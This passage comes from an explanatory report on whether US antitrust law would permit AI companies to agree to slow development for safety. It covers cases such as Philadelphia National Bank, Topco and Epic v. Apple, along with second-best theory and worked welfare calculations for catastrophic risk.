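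In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court held that a boycott by lawyers was illegal, even assuming that it had led to better representation for poor defendants. Washington, D.C., paid private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour out of court to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. About 100 lawyers did most of this work. In September 1983, some 90 percent of them stopped taking new cases, and within two weeks the city had raised their pay to $35 an hour. Justice John Paul Stevens, who had also written the engineers opinion, was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that the city would not have raised them without the boycott. He compared the per se rule to a speed limit, which applies even to drivers who could safely go faster.

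The city paid the lawyers, not the defendants who got better representation. In that respect the case resembles a slowdown agreement that protects bystanders more than the engineers' case does. It differs in that the lawyers were openly trying to raise their own pay. O'Keefe notes that courts tend to be more lenient toward professional rules when the members gain nothing from them, but AI companies might find it hard to show that they gain nothing from a slower race.

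The companies may lobby together for a legal speed limit, because antitrust law does not forbid joint lobbying. But under Stevens's opinion, they may not hold back products to pressure Congress. Stevens quoted an earlier decision in which the Court warned that companies could otherwise excuse limits on output as attempts to "spur legislative action".

### Courts more open to quality and social aims

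Lower courts have sometimes been more receptive. In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Committee on Quackery that worked to eliminate chiropractic, the treatment of back pain and other complaints by manipulating the spine. The AMA's code of ethics told doctors not to associate professionally with "unscientific practitioners", and in 1966 its delegates called chiropractic an unscientific cult. Doctors who followed the code could not refer patients to chiropractors or accept patients from them. Chiropractors sued in 1976, but the jury sided with the doctors.

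In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the instructions had let the jury give too much weight to the doctors' motives. But it also offered the doctors a new defense. If the chiropractors proved that the rule restricted competition, the doctors could still win by showing that

- they were genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of their own patients;
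- the concern was objectively reasonable;
- it was their main motive; and
- no rule less harmful to competition would have met it.

The appeals court limited the defense to concern for the doctors' own patients. It held that concern for the rest of the public, "however genuine and well-informed", could not justify economic action against competitors. Doctors who thought chiropractic endangered the public could take their case to the legislature. The court created this defense for a question of medical ethics, and other judges might not extend it to AI companies. If they did, a developer could cite the safety of its own users but not that of bystanders, whose safety is the main reason for a slowdown.

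The AMA failed even this test. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, Manion (1990) upheld its defeat at the second trial. The trial judge had found that the AMA proved neither that its concern was reasonable throughout the boycott nor that only a nationwide conspiracy would have protected patients.

A second example comes from university financial aid. The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used to agree on how much a family should pay when more than one of them admitted the same student. They also agreed to give aid only to students who needed it, so they could not bid against one another for talented students from rich families. The Justice Department sued in 1991, and only MIT went to trial. MIT lost, but in *United States v. Brown University* (1993), another federal appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider. MIT had argued that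 the agreement stretched the aid budget to more poor students, and that a more diverse student body gave everyone a better education.

The appeals court distinguished MIT's arguments from those of the engineers and dentists, who had claimed that customers would choose badly in a free market. MIT claimed to be giving poor students choices that a free market would deny them. The case then settled, so no court decided whether the benefits justified the agreement. Congress passed a limited exemption for colleges like MIT in 1994 and let it lapse in 2022.

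### Safety as part of what customers buy

*Brown University* suggests that AI companies might best present a safety agreement by saying that customers want safe AI and that the agreement helps them get it, without saying that competition is dangerous. Safety would then be part of product quality, which the consumer welfare standard already counts. If a delay costs each customer $5 worth of new features but prevents $7 worth of harmful errors, each customer gains $2.

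The companies would still have to explain why competition had not already made their products that safe. Their best answer is that customers cannot tell which products are safe, so a careful company cannot charge more for its care and careless rivals can undercut it. O'Keefe finds support in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), which concerned a dentists' rule restricting advertisements for discounts. The Supreme Court called for a full review of the rule's effects, partly because patients struggle to judge dental work. In the Court's example, a patient with a broken filling may not know whether to blame "a very tough walnut" or the dentist.

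O'Keefe suggests that a professional body for AI engineers could adopt an ethical rule against building unsafe AI. He argues that courts might judge such a rule under the rule of reason, but he does not predict that they would uphold it. On his reading of the cases, the benefits must go to customers, so a reduction in danger to the general public would not count. His argument also does not cover rules that directly limit price or output. He thinks a ban on unsafe AI does not do this, since it only keeps a defective product off the market. It would be harder to say the same of a promise to release *every* new model six months late.

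Shared testing fits the quality argument better. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated the safety of models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes this evaluation as the first of its kind. Published test results help customers choose and don't remove any product from the market. The Supreme Court has also recognized that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and members of the standard-setting body with a commercial interest cannot bias them.

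Whether competition can supply safety without an agreement depends on the type of harm. Competition works best when buyers can observe how safe a product is, bear the risk themselves, and can change that risk through their own choice of product.

| Harm | Can buyers observe the risk? | Do buyers bear it? | Does one buyer's choice change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective chatbot answer | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
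| Data leak | Barely, until it happens | Mostly | Partly |
| Catastrophe | No | Yes, along with everyone else | Hardly at all |

Suppose a chatbot gives a user the wrong dose for a medicine. The mistake hurts the user, who could reduce the risk by switching to a more accurate chatbot. Accuracy is hard for users to judge because they don't already know the right dose. But reviews and published tests help, and a company whose chatbot keeps making such mistakes will lose customers. Competition works less well if the user is a doctor, because the patient bears the risk but did not choose the chatbot.

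A data leak is a harder case. Customers cannot inspect a company's security and often learn that it was poor only after a leak. They suffer most of the harm, but the leak may also expose secrets they typed in about friends or colleagues. Customers who leave protect what they would have typed in later, but perhaps not what they have already handed over.

Competition authorities already treat privacy as an aspect of quality. When Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, the European Commission worried that the deal might marginalise competitors such as Xing, a German professional network that seemed to protect its users' privacy better. The Commission counted the possible loss of that option as a harm to consumers and approved the deal only after Microsoft committed to protecting competing networks.

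Privacy fits the consumer welfare standard because people can lose it individually and can sometimes switch to a company that protects it better. But some privacy risk is shared. In 2023, hackers got into about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe, using passwords obtained elsewhere. They then used a feature that connects relatives to collect information on about 6.9 million people, so a strong password did not protect users whose relatives had chosen badly.

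Catastrophic risk is the hardest kind of risk to treat as a matter of product quality, because nobody can observe the probability of a disaster directly or learn much from a clean record. A company that runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe each year has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without one, and a company that runs a tenth of that risk has a 99.9 percent chance. Customers looking back on those ten years could hardly tell the two companies apart.

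Commercial pressure may therefore lead companies to make AI safer in some ways and neglect others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that companies may profit from safety if customers demand it or regulation is threatened, but worries that racing will distort the calculation. Companies have good reason to fix wrong answers because customers complain about them, but customers see little of the work that would prevent a catastrophe. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

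### Why potential victims may pay nothing for prevention

Better information would not solve the whole problem, because one customer's subscription hardly changes the risk of a disaster. Even well-informed customers could therefore forgo protection.

Suppose a company has ten million customers. If it charged each of them an extra $60 a year and spent the money on safety, it could cut the annual chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that each customer would pay $1,000 a year for that much personal protection, which values a life at $10 million, roughly what US regulators assume. If everyone pays, each customer gives up $60 and gets $1,000 worth of safety.

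If every payment contributes equally, one customer's $60 reduces the risk by 1 in 100 billion, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to that customer. The other customers' payments provide almost all of the protection, and the customer gets it without paying. Someone who cares only about their own safety would therefore buy the cheaper product from another company. But if all the customers do the same, nobody pays and the risk stays the same. Because of this free-rider problem, their purchases would show no demand for preventing a catastrophe, although together they would gain $9.4 billion a year by paying for it.

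That $9.4 billion goes entirely to customers, so an agreement that made every company charge for the extra safety could in principle benefit buyers, even without counting any bystanders. This is probably the best argument that the consumer welfare standard can accommodate catastrophic risk. It is legally weak, however, because companies that agreed to add $60 to their prices would be fixing prices, which falls under the per se rule. Even under the rule of reason, they would have to argue that customers are worse off when they are free to choose.

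The companies could reply that, unlike the dentists, they are not accusing anyone of choosing foolishly. Each customer makes a sensible choice, and the harm comes from everyone making it. This is a real economic difference, and none of the three Supreme Court decisions addressed it. But in the engineers' case, the Court was willing to assume that competition sometimes fails to deliver its usual benefits, and it still refused to let judges ask whether competition was good or bad. A lower court would therefore find it hard to make an exception for this kind of free riding.

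Some buyers have stronger reasons to pay, such as those who care about strangers. In this example a single $60 payment saves 0.08 lives a year on average, because the tiny reduction in risk protects 8 billion people. Someone who valued those lives even slightly might pay gladly, as some people pay extra for fair-trade coffee, but would need to know which company was safer. Very large buyers also have a stronger reason to pay. A government that provided a tenth of a developer's revenue could insist on better safeguards and expect its demand to make a difference.

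A client who commissions a bridge from engineers decides how much to spend on its design and may be held responsible if it collapses. The Court's presumption that buyers will get the safety they want is therefore more plausible for bridges than for AI subscriptions.

Even if subscribers paid for all the protection worth buying for themselves, they would be paying for only a small part of its value. Cutting the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives on average, and only 1,000 of those are the company's customers.

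## Philadelphia National Bank: benefits to people outside the market

A slowdown agreement might protect bystanders. That protection would be an out-of-market benefit, meaning a gain to people other than the buyers in the market where competition suffers. US courts have been reluctant to count such benefits, mainly because of *Philadelphia National Bank*, a decision about a merger between two banks.

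### The merger and its defenses

In November 1960, the boards of the Philadelphia National Bank and the Girard Trust Corn Exchange Bank approved a merger. The banks were the second and third largest of the 42 commercial banks in Philadelphia and its three neighboring counties, which had 108 banks in 1947. The new bank would have held about 36 percent of local deposits. The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, approved the deal, partly because a larger bank could compete nationally and help the city attract industry. The Justice Department sued the day after the Comptroller's approval.

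The U.S. Supreme Court blocked the merger in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). The banks had argued, among other things, that the merger would help very large borrowers. The two biggest Philadelphia banks could each lend a single customer no more than $8 million, and a merged bank could compete with New York banks for larger loans. The Court replied that this justification would have no natural limit, because all the banks in Philadelphia could merge into one and still be smaller than the largest bank in New York.

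The banks also argued that the region needed a bigger bank to stimulate its economy. This is closer to the argument for AI safety, because the people who benefited would not have to be bank customers. The Court held that "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits" could not save a merger that may substantially lessen competition, and it did not ask whether the region would benefit. It said that judges were not competent to make such a large value choice, and that Congress had already made it by banning anticompetitive mergers, whether harmless or harmful.

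The opinion left a little room for mergers that prevent a disaster. The Court said that the Clayton Act does not exclude a defense that a merger is necessary to keep a bank solvent. It added in a footnote that the usual defense for failing companies might be somewhat broader for banks, because a bank failure hurts the public more than other business failures do. In dissent, Justice John Marshall Harlan called a bank failure "a community disaster" and thought Congress had left the whole question of bank mergers to bank regulators. In 1966 Congress changed the law to allow a bank merger if its benefits to the community clearly outweigh the loss of competition, but there is no equivalent statute for AI companies.

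### How firm is the bar?

For mergers, the bar on counting benefits outside the market rests partly on the wording of the Clayton Act, which covers a loss of competition "in any line of commerce", so harm in one market is enough to violate it. The Sherman Act has no such phrase, so for a slowdown agreement the bar depends more on what judges have said.

The U.S. Supreme Court discussed benefits outside the market most fully in *United States v. Topco Associates, Inc.* (1972). Topco was a cooperative of about 25 regional supermarket chains that bought own-brand groceries together to compete with giants such as A&P and Safeway. Each member could sell Topco products only in its own territory. The trial judge found that the members' stronger competition with the giants far outweighed any loss of competition in Topco products. The Supreme Court reversed and applied the per se rule. It said that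 judges cannot meaningfully weigh competition in one sector against competition in another, and that only Congress may sacrifice one for the other. It trusted companies even less than judges, because "private forces are too keenly aware of their own interests".

Justice Blackmun agreed only because he thought the per se rule was too well established to oppose. He predicted that the decision would help the biggest chains get bigger. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, pointing out that there were no Topco products to compete over until the cooperative created them.

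Government enforcers were slightly more flexible for a time. Under their 2010 merger guidelines, they might tolerate a merger that harmed one market if the harm was "inextricably linked" to benefits in another, so that no remedy could remove the harm without losing the benefits. The exception was meant for large benefits and small harms. In a slowdown agreement, the harm and the benefits are arguably linked in this way, since the delay itself is supposed to provide the safety, but a long delay of a popular product is not a small harm. The guidelines also covered only mergers, and the 2023 version dropped the exception.

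The Supreme Court has since weighed one group's gains against another's losses by treating both groups as part of the same market. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the government challenged contracts that stopped shops from steering customers toward credit cards with lower fees. American Express charged shops more than its rivals did and spent some of the money on rewards for cardholders. The Court put shops and cardholders in a single market because every card payment needs one of each. The government had shown that shops paid more, but it lost because it had not shown harm to the market as a whole. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer would have made American Express prove that cardholders' gains justified the shops' losses, and he expected it to struggle. A bystander to AI risk is on neither side of such a transaction, so this approach would not help AI companies much in getting around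 the bar on out-of-market benefits.

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the athletes and the fans were in different markets. The NCAA, which governs American college sports, defended its limits on athletes' pay and benefits by arguing that fans prefer to watch amateurs. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the rule of reason applied and upheld an order against limits on education-related benefits. But the trial judge had let the NCAA keep its limits on other pay, partly because they might preserve demand among fans. The athletes had not objected in principle to weighing fans' interests against their own, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether judges may do so. In *Supreme Court Punts On Real Change for NCAA Players With Narrow Decision*, the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute complained that employers use consumer benefits to excuse collusion against workers. A federal appeals court in Chicago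 took a similar view in a 2023 case about McDonald's workers.

The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the judge in *Buist*, faced the question in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023). Epic, a video game company, objected that Apple made iPhone users get apps through its own store, which charged developers a commission of up to 30 percent. Apple replied that its control kept phones secure. Epic said this security helped Apple sell phones, but the lost competition was in game purchases, a different market.

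The judges called the Supreme Court's precedents on whether to count benefits in other markets "not clear". They noted that *Topco* gave Epic some support, but that the Supreme Court had considered such benefits in at least two later cases. They left the question open because they found that security also led people to buy more apps, which made it a benefit in the market at issue. The American Antitrust Institute, in *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space*, thought the court was leaning toward allowing defenses based on benefits in other markets.

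Even so, AI companies that agreed to slow down would have trouble relying on *Epic*. The judges stressed that Apple had not made a deal with Google. Customers who cared more about price than security could buy an Android phone. If all the leading AI companies slow down together, customers who would rather have the faster, riskier product can't get it from any of them.

### Courts already choose between consumers

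In *Antitrust's Consumer Tradeoffs*, Weinstein (2026) argues that judges compare different people's gains and losses far more often than the usual account of the consumer welfare standard suggests. His main examples include *American Express* and *Brooke Group* (1993), which concerned predatory pricing, or selling below cost to weaken a rival. The plaintiff in a predatory pricing case must show that the company would probably recover its losses later through high prices. If people who buy during the price war gain more than later buyers lose, the later buyers have no remedy.

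Some of the choices are less obvious. Judges usually treat higher output as good for consumers, which favors casual customers over addicts when the product is something like gambling. When makers of computer parts fix prices, federal law generally lets computer manufacturers recover damages but not the people who bought the computers, even if the manufacturers passed the whole increase on to them. Weinstein finds that the losers in such cases are often poorer and less powerful than the winners, though he accepts that in predatory pricing, who wins and who loses is mostly a matter of luck.

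His examples weaken the claim in *Topco* that courts cannot compare gains and losses across groups, but they are less useful as precedents for protecting bystanders. The rule on computer buyers, for instance, determines who may collect damages and does not require a judge to compare gains and losses. In nearly all of his examples, the people on both sides buy or sell something.

Weinstein also wants judges to make fewer of these trade-offs. Where a trade-off is unavoidable, he would make the defendant prove that the gains outweigh the harm. AI companies would then have to prove that their agreement reduced the risk of catastrophe enough to justify the delay.

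Other scholars would let judges consider more out-of-market benefits. Gregory Werden would accept them in rule-of-reason cases if there were clear and convincing evidence that an agreement mainly protected competition in another market. John Yun would count gains in closely connected markets, such as those to app users when a restriction hurts app developers. By contrast, Laura Alexander and Steven Salop, who write about harm to workers, would exclude out-of-market benefits or at least require them to be disproportionately large. Even the more permissive proposals concern benefits in other markets, while preventing a catastrophe protects people whether or not they take part in those markets.

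### Is protection from catastrophe outside the market?

As the free-rider example showed, subscribers can gain from a lower risk of catastrophe. AI companies could argue that this benefit falls inside the market, even if benefits to bystanders do not count. The Court never said in *Philadelphia National Bank* that a benefit stops counting because people outside the market share it. In *Epic*, the court counted security as a benefit to app buyers even though it also helped Apple compete in a different market.

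The plaintiffs could answer that everyone on the planet gets this protection, so subscribers would keep it if they canceled. The Ninth Circuit asks whether a restriction is a way of competing, for example by appealing more to consumers, and protection that people get without subscribing does not make the product more attractive. Apple's security was different because customers had to buy an iPhone to get it.

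The companies' argument would also be hard to limit, because almost any cartel in a polluting industry could use it. Suppose steelmakers agreed to produce less steel and defended the agreement by saying that it reduced air pollution. Steel buyers breathe the same air as everyone else, so the steelmakers could claim a benefit to buyers too. European competition authorities have considered whether to count such benefits when assessing environmental agreements, and they have not all reached the same answer.

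The economic argument for counting subscribers' safety seems sound, but a US court would probably treat the benefit as out-of-market, because otherwise the bar on counting out-of-market benefits would exclude very little.

### The same slowdown, counted two ways

A hypothetical example shows how much the result can depend on whether courts count benefits to people outside the market. Suppose a slowdown agreement costs 50 million subscribers $60 each in delayed improvements, or $3 billion in total. It also reduces by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people. The example values each life at $10 million.

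The reduction in risk saves 8,000 lives on average, worth $80 billion. Only 50 of those lives are subscribers', worth $0.5 billion. The agreement's benefits therefore far exceed its costs if everyone is counted, but fall short of them if only subscribers are.

To find the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the agreement, divide its cost by the total value of the lives at stake:

break-even reduction = cost ÷ (number of people × value of a life)

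For subscribers, this is $3 billion ÷ (50 million × $10 million), or 6 in a million. For everyone, it is $3 billion ÷ (8 billion × $10 million), or about 4 in 100 million. A national government might count only its own residents, so the table also includes the United States, with about 340 million people, on the assumption that all the subscribers live there.

| Whose safety counts | Lives saved on average | Value of lives saved | Cost to subscribers | Break-even reduction in risk |
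|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 50 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | 6 in a million |
| US residents | 340 | $3.4 billion | $3 billion | 0.9 in a million |
| Everyone | 8,000 | $80 billion | $3 billion | 4 in 100 million |

Counting the benefit to bystanders changes the verdict only when the agreement reduces risk by between 4 in 100 million and 6 in a million. Below that range, the agreement fails even with that benefit included. Above it, the benefit to subscribers alone justifies the cost.

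But a court that counted everyone's safety would also have to count everyone's losses from the delay, which could reverse the verdict again. In the earlier example about medical progress, a year's delay led to about 600,000 deaths. At that rate, a five-day delay would cause as many deaths as the agreement prevents on average. The judges in *Philadelphia National Bank* had reason to worry about an "ultimate reckoning", since a court can't easily know whether it has counted every gain and loss.

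### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million in these calculations is what economists call the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, or the extra wages they demand for dangerous work, so it does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

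In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this figure to AI. For an average American, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000. That is more than the country's annual output per person, about $85,000. The sum can exceed a year's output because it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans facing a death rate of about 0.3 percent gave up about 4 percent of a year's output.

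How much society should spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, *s*, satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones starts with cautious numbers. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1 percent, and a life is worth 180 times what a person consumes in a year, the product of the three is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income. Under his main assumptions, which include much more effective spending, the answer rises to 15.8 percent a year for ten years. In some scenarios, where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount is zero. Jones has to assume how effective the spending is, and the answer is very sensitive to that assumption.

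These results ignore future generations and rest on what people would pay for their own survival, so they apply directly to the subscribers. Someone who accepts a 1 percent risk of catastrophe would find the $60 delay worthwhile if it removed 0.06 percent of that risk. The harder problem would then be persuading a court to accept any probability at all. However, Jones studies spending on safety while AI development continues, whereas a slowdown postpones AI's benefits. In earlier work, he found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes.

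The $10 million figure comes from the United States, and most of the people in the example live elsewhere. Poorer people can't pay as much to avoid a risk, however much they want to live, so estimates based on willingness to pay tend to be lower in poorer countries. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American level. If the value of a life fell in proportion, it would average about $1.7 million, and the 8,000 lives would be worth about $13 billion instead of $80 billion.

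Adjusting for income treats a death in Malawi as a smaller loss than a death in Ohio, which many people find unacceptable. Using the American figure everywhere avoids this, but the result no longer measures what people would pay. It reflects a moral judgment that everyone's life should count equally, much like the judgment the Canadian tribunal struggled to make when choosing weights for propane buyers. In the invented example, either approach favors the agreement if the cost to subscribers is the only cost. The $3 billion cost would outweigh the 8,000 lives only if the average value of a life were below $375,000.

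## The polluting monopolist: when less competition raises welfare

US courts presume that more competition is better, and they mostly refuse to hear evidence that a particular market is an exception. Economists have known since the 1950s that some markets can be exceptions. For example, a polluting monopoly can be better for society than several competing firms that pollute.

### The theory of second best

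In economic theory, competition produces an efficient result only if many conditions hold, including that no firm can set its own price, buyers know what they are getting, and nobody can push costs onto outsiders. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions fails and cannot be fixed, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. An economy that meets eight of ten conditions may therefore do better than one that meets nine.

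This result gives policymakers no general rule. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, stressed that the effect of a reform depends on its context. He was answering the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought governments unable to find the second-best policy should often apply the ordinary rules wherever they can. American antitrust practice is close to Ng's advice. Bork, for instance, rejected second-best arguments partly because he thought judges could not do the analysis.

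James Buchanan applied the theory to pollution in "External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure" (1969). Competing firms that don't pay for their pollution sell too much. A monopolist tends to sell too little, because it has to cut its price to sell more. Because these errors are in opposite directions, a polluting monopolist may come closer to the right output than competing polluters would.

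### A worked example

Suppose a product costs 20 a unit to make, and each unit does 30 of harm to bystanders. The price at which buyers will take *Q* units is

*P* = 100 − *Q*

Competing firms drive the price down to 20 and sell 80 units. A monopolist maximizes its profit, (*P* − 20) × *Q*, by charging 60 and selling 40. But each unit costs society 50, including the harm from pollution, so the best output is 50 units, where the last buyer values the product at 50.

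Net social welfare is the value of the product to buyers, minus the cost of making it, minus the harm:

*W* = (100*Q* − *Q*²/2) − 20*Q* − 30*Q* = 50*Q* − *Q*²/2

| | Units | Price | Consumer surplus | Profit or tax revenue | Harm to bystanders | Net social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 80 | 20 | 3,200 | 0 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Monopoly | 40 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
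| Optimum | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,250 |

Monopoly costs buyers 2,400, but owners gain 1,600 and bystanders gain 1,200, so society gains 400 overall. A judge who considered only consumer surplus would still choose competition, by 3,200 to 800. A judge who also counted profits but ignored bystanders would do the same, by 3,200 to 2,400. The consumer welfare standard can therefore favor the outcome that is worse for society, even if it is expanded to include profits.

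With less pollution, the standard gets the right answer. If each unit does only 10 of harm, competition wins by 2,400 to 2,000. To find where the verdict changes, call the harm per unit *h* and set the two totals equal:

3,200 − 80*h* = 2,400 − 40*h*

The solution is *h* = 20. Competition is better below that level, and monopoly is better above it.

But monopoly gives little protection against very large harms. The monopolist pays for none of the damage, so it sells 40 units no matter how harmful they are. If the harm exceeds 60 a unit, society would be better off without the product than with the monopoly.

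### A tax would do better

The obvious objection is that the government could tax the pollution. A tax of 30 a unit would make competing firms charge 50 and sell 50 units, which is the optimum. Buyers would keep a surplus of 1,250, compared with 800 under monopoly, and the government would collect 1,500, exactly enough to compensate the bystanders. A law that made firms pay for the damage would have the same effect on output, as long as they could afford to pay.

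The tax works less well on a monopolist, which was Buchanan's main point. It would lead the monopolist to cut its output from 40 units to 25, and net social welfare would fall from 1,200 to about 938. To get 50 units from the monopolist, the government would have to subsidize it by 20 a unit.

This shows why second-best problems are awkward for regulators who each control one policy. If the monopoly is initially untaxed, an antitrust agency acting alone would lower welfare to 800 by restoring competition, and an environmental agency acting alone would lower it to 938 by imposing the tax. If both acted, welfare would rise to 1,250.

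Plott argued in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* that when a factory's smoke does the damage, it is usually a mistake to tax the factory's product instead of the smoke. Suppose a filter that costs 5 a unit would remove all the harm in the example. A tax on the smoke would give firms a reason to install it, but a tax on the product would not. Competing firms with filters would charge 25 and sell 75 units, and net social welfare would be about 2,813, more than double the optimum without filters. Monopoly would then have no welfare advantage over competition.

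An agreement among competitors to install filters would therefore do far more good than an agreement to sell less. Buyers would lose about 387 of consumer surplus, compared with 2,400 under monopoly. But the price would still rise, so a court that considered only buyers might object to both agreements.

### Oil and cigarettes

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1974 that "the monopolist is the conservationist's friend". The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a real cartel that restricts the supply of a polluting product. In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024) used data on the costs and capacity of nearly all the world's oil fields to simulate a perfectly competitive oil market from 1970 to 2021. They then compared its emissions with actual emissions to estimate OPEC's effect.

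They estimate that market power kept about 68 billion tons of carbon dioxide out of the air over those years, roughly four years of emissions from oil at today's rate. Higher prices reduced consumption, which avoided about $5.6 trillion in climate damage. But OPEC's oil is generally cheaper and cleaner to extract than other oil, and when OPEC produced less, dirtier producers replaced part of its output. That added about $1.5 trillion in damage, leaving a net benefit of about $4.1 trillion.

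The estimate assumes that a ton of carbon dioxide does $250 of damage. At the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $190, the benefit would be about $3.1 trillion. Asker and colleagues find that the climate benefit exceeds the losses from market power, but they don't endorse OPEC. They leave out how much money OPEC moved from oil buyers to oil producers, which a court applying the consumer welfare standard would put first.

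The result could change if customers can switch to a dirtier fuel. Hart and Gars (2022), in *The black paradox*, model an oil monopolist whose high prices lead power stations to burn coal instead. Coal is dirtier than oil, so emissions can rise in the short run. They can also rise in the long run if the coal would otherwise have stayed in the ground until clean energy replaced it.

A similar problem could arise if only some AI companies agreed to slow down. Their customers might move to a less careful developer outside the agreement, which could raise the risk of a catastrophe.

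Cartels also restrict what is profitable to restrict, which may have little to do with what is dangerous. Hammer (2000) notes in *Antitrust beyond Competition* that one alleged motive for delaying pollution controls in the American smog case was that no carmaker expected to recover their cost, since the benefits would go mostly to other people. The externality that might justify a cartel in Buchanan's argument thus allegedly gave the carmakers a reason to form a harmful one.

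Cigarettes may be closer to the worked example, because more smoking generally means more harm. In 1911 the government broke up the American Tobacco Company, a near-monopoly. Within two years, cigarette output was almost double its 1909 level. Hammer cites the economists Ellen Gulbrandsen and Susan Skeath, who calculated that Americans might have been better off if the government had left the company intact.

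### Could a court make the trade-off?

Hammer argues that antitrust courts should be willing to approve a cartel or merger of this kind. He would keep the usual presumptions against such conduct but let defendants rebut them, even where the per se rule now applies. They would have to prove four things by clear and convincing evidence:

- the market has an identifiable failure, such as pollution that nobody pays for;
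- their conduct raises total welfare, including the effects of that failure;
- it won't substantially obstruct a better remedy later; and
- no less restrictive conduct would achieve the same gain.

He thinks cigarette companies that fixed prices might meet this test. They could show that smoking harms other people, for instance through secondhand smoke, and that a higher price would reduce that harm by more than it hurt smokers and the companies combined. The government could still raise cigarette taxes later. However, the companies might not want to use the defense because they would have to prove in public how much damage their product does, and AI companies would face the same embarrassment.

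Hammer accepts that taxes or regulation might deal with pollution better than a cartel. But he points to evidence that cigarette taxes were well below the full social cost of smoking. A judge can't enact a tax, so a court may have to choose between a cartel and no remedy.

He also responds to the objection that the calculations are too hard for courts. Economists already use sales data to predict how a merger will affect prices, and juries routinely put a value on broken contracts and injuries. This is a good answer for the buyers' side of the calculation, since checkout records show how customers respond to prices. It is weaker for harm to bystanders, who leave no such records. Researchers can estimate the harm from smoking by studying millions of smokers, but they have no comparable data on AI catastrophes.

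The precision a court needs depends on how close the case is. In the worked example, a judge would only have to know whether the harm was above or below 20 a unit. An estimate of 30 to 50 would settle the matter. Estimates of catastrophic risk are usually more like 5 to 100, a range too wide to show which side of 20 the harm falls on.

Hammer limits the defense to problems within a single market, because tracing effects through the whole economy would overwhelm a court. He would leave trade-offs between markets to Congress. Pollution counts as a problem within the market that causes it, even though its victims may not be customers, so his defense could cover AI risks to bystanders. But the case of oil and coal shows that an effect in a neighboring market can reverse the result. He answers that courts should define markets broadly enough to include the strongest connections.

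He designed the strict standard of proof so that judges, at least until they had more experience, would err mostly by rejecting good agreements. That is sensible if mistakes in both directions do about the same harm. With catastrophic risk, wrongly blocking a useful agreement could do far more harm than needlessly delaying a product. But approving a sham safety agreement could also be disastrous if it led companies to take less care.

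Hammer suggests that the enforcement agencies could start by considering such trade-offs when they decide which cases to bring. This would be easier than changing the law, but it would not have prevented *Buist*, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the agencies decide.

### Where AI differs from a polluting factory

In Buchanan's argument, monopoly helps because each unit sold does some harm. Most catastrophic risk from AI doesn't depend on how many subscriptions are sold, since a single release of a dangerous model might cause a disaster.

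This difference can reverse the result. Suppose the buyers and production costs are the same, but releasing the technology causes 2,000 of expected harm however many units are sold. Net social welfare is then 1,200 under competition and 400 under monopoly. The monopolist's higher price hurts buyers without reducing the expected harm.

Expected harm could instead depend on the number of developers. Suppose four competing companies would each release a model, a monopolist would release only one, and each model adds 500 of expected harm. Welfare is then 1,900 under monopoly and 1,200 under competition.

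| What the harm depends on | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold: 30 each | 800 | 1,200 |
| Whether anyone releases the technology: 2,000 in total | 1,200 | 400 |
| Number of models released: 500 each | 1,200 | 1,900 |

Anyone defending a merger or cartel on safety grounds therefore has to explain what causes the danger and how the deal would change it. Showing that AI is dangerous and that the deal would reduce sales isn't enough.

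A slowdown agreement differs from a monopoly because the companies could keep competing on the price of their existing models. Buyers would wait longer for improvements but might not pay more for what they already have. The agreement would also change when new models are released, which may matter more for safety than the number of subscriptions.

Asker and colleagues point out that oil a cartel leaves in the ground this year may come out later, so the cartel mainly changes how fast the carbon reaches the air. Delaying emissions still has some value because the damage comes later. Delaying AI could be worth much more if companies used the time to make their systems safer, but a system released six months late with the same flaws could do just as much damage. This is why economic models of the AI race treat speed and safety as separate choices.

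## Economic models of the AI race: when competition lowers safety

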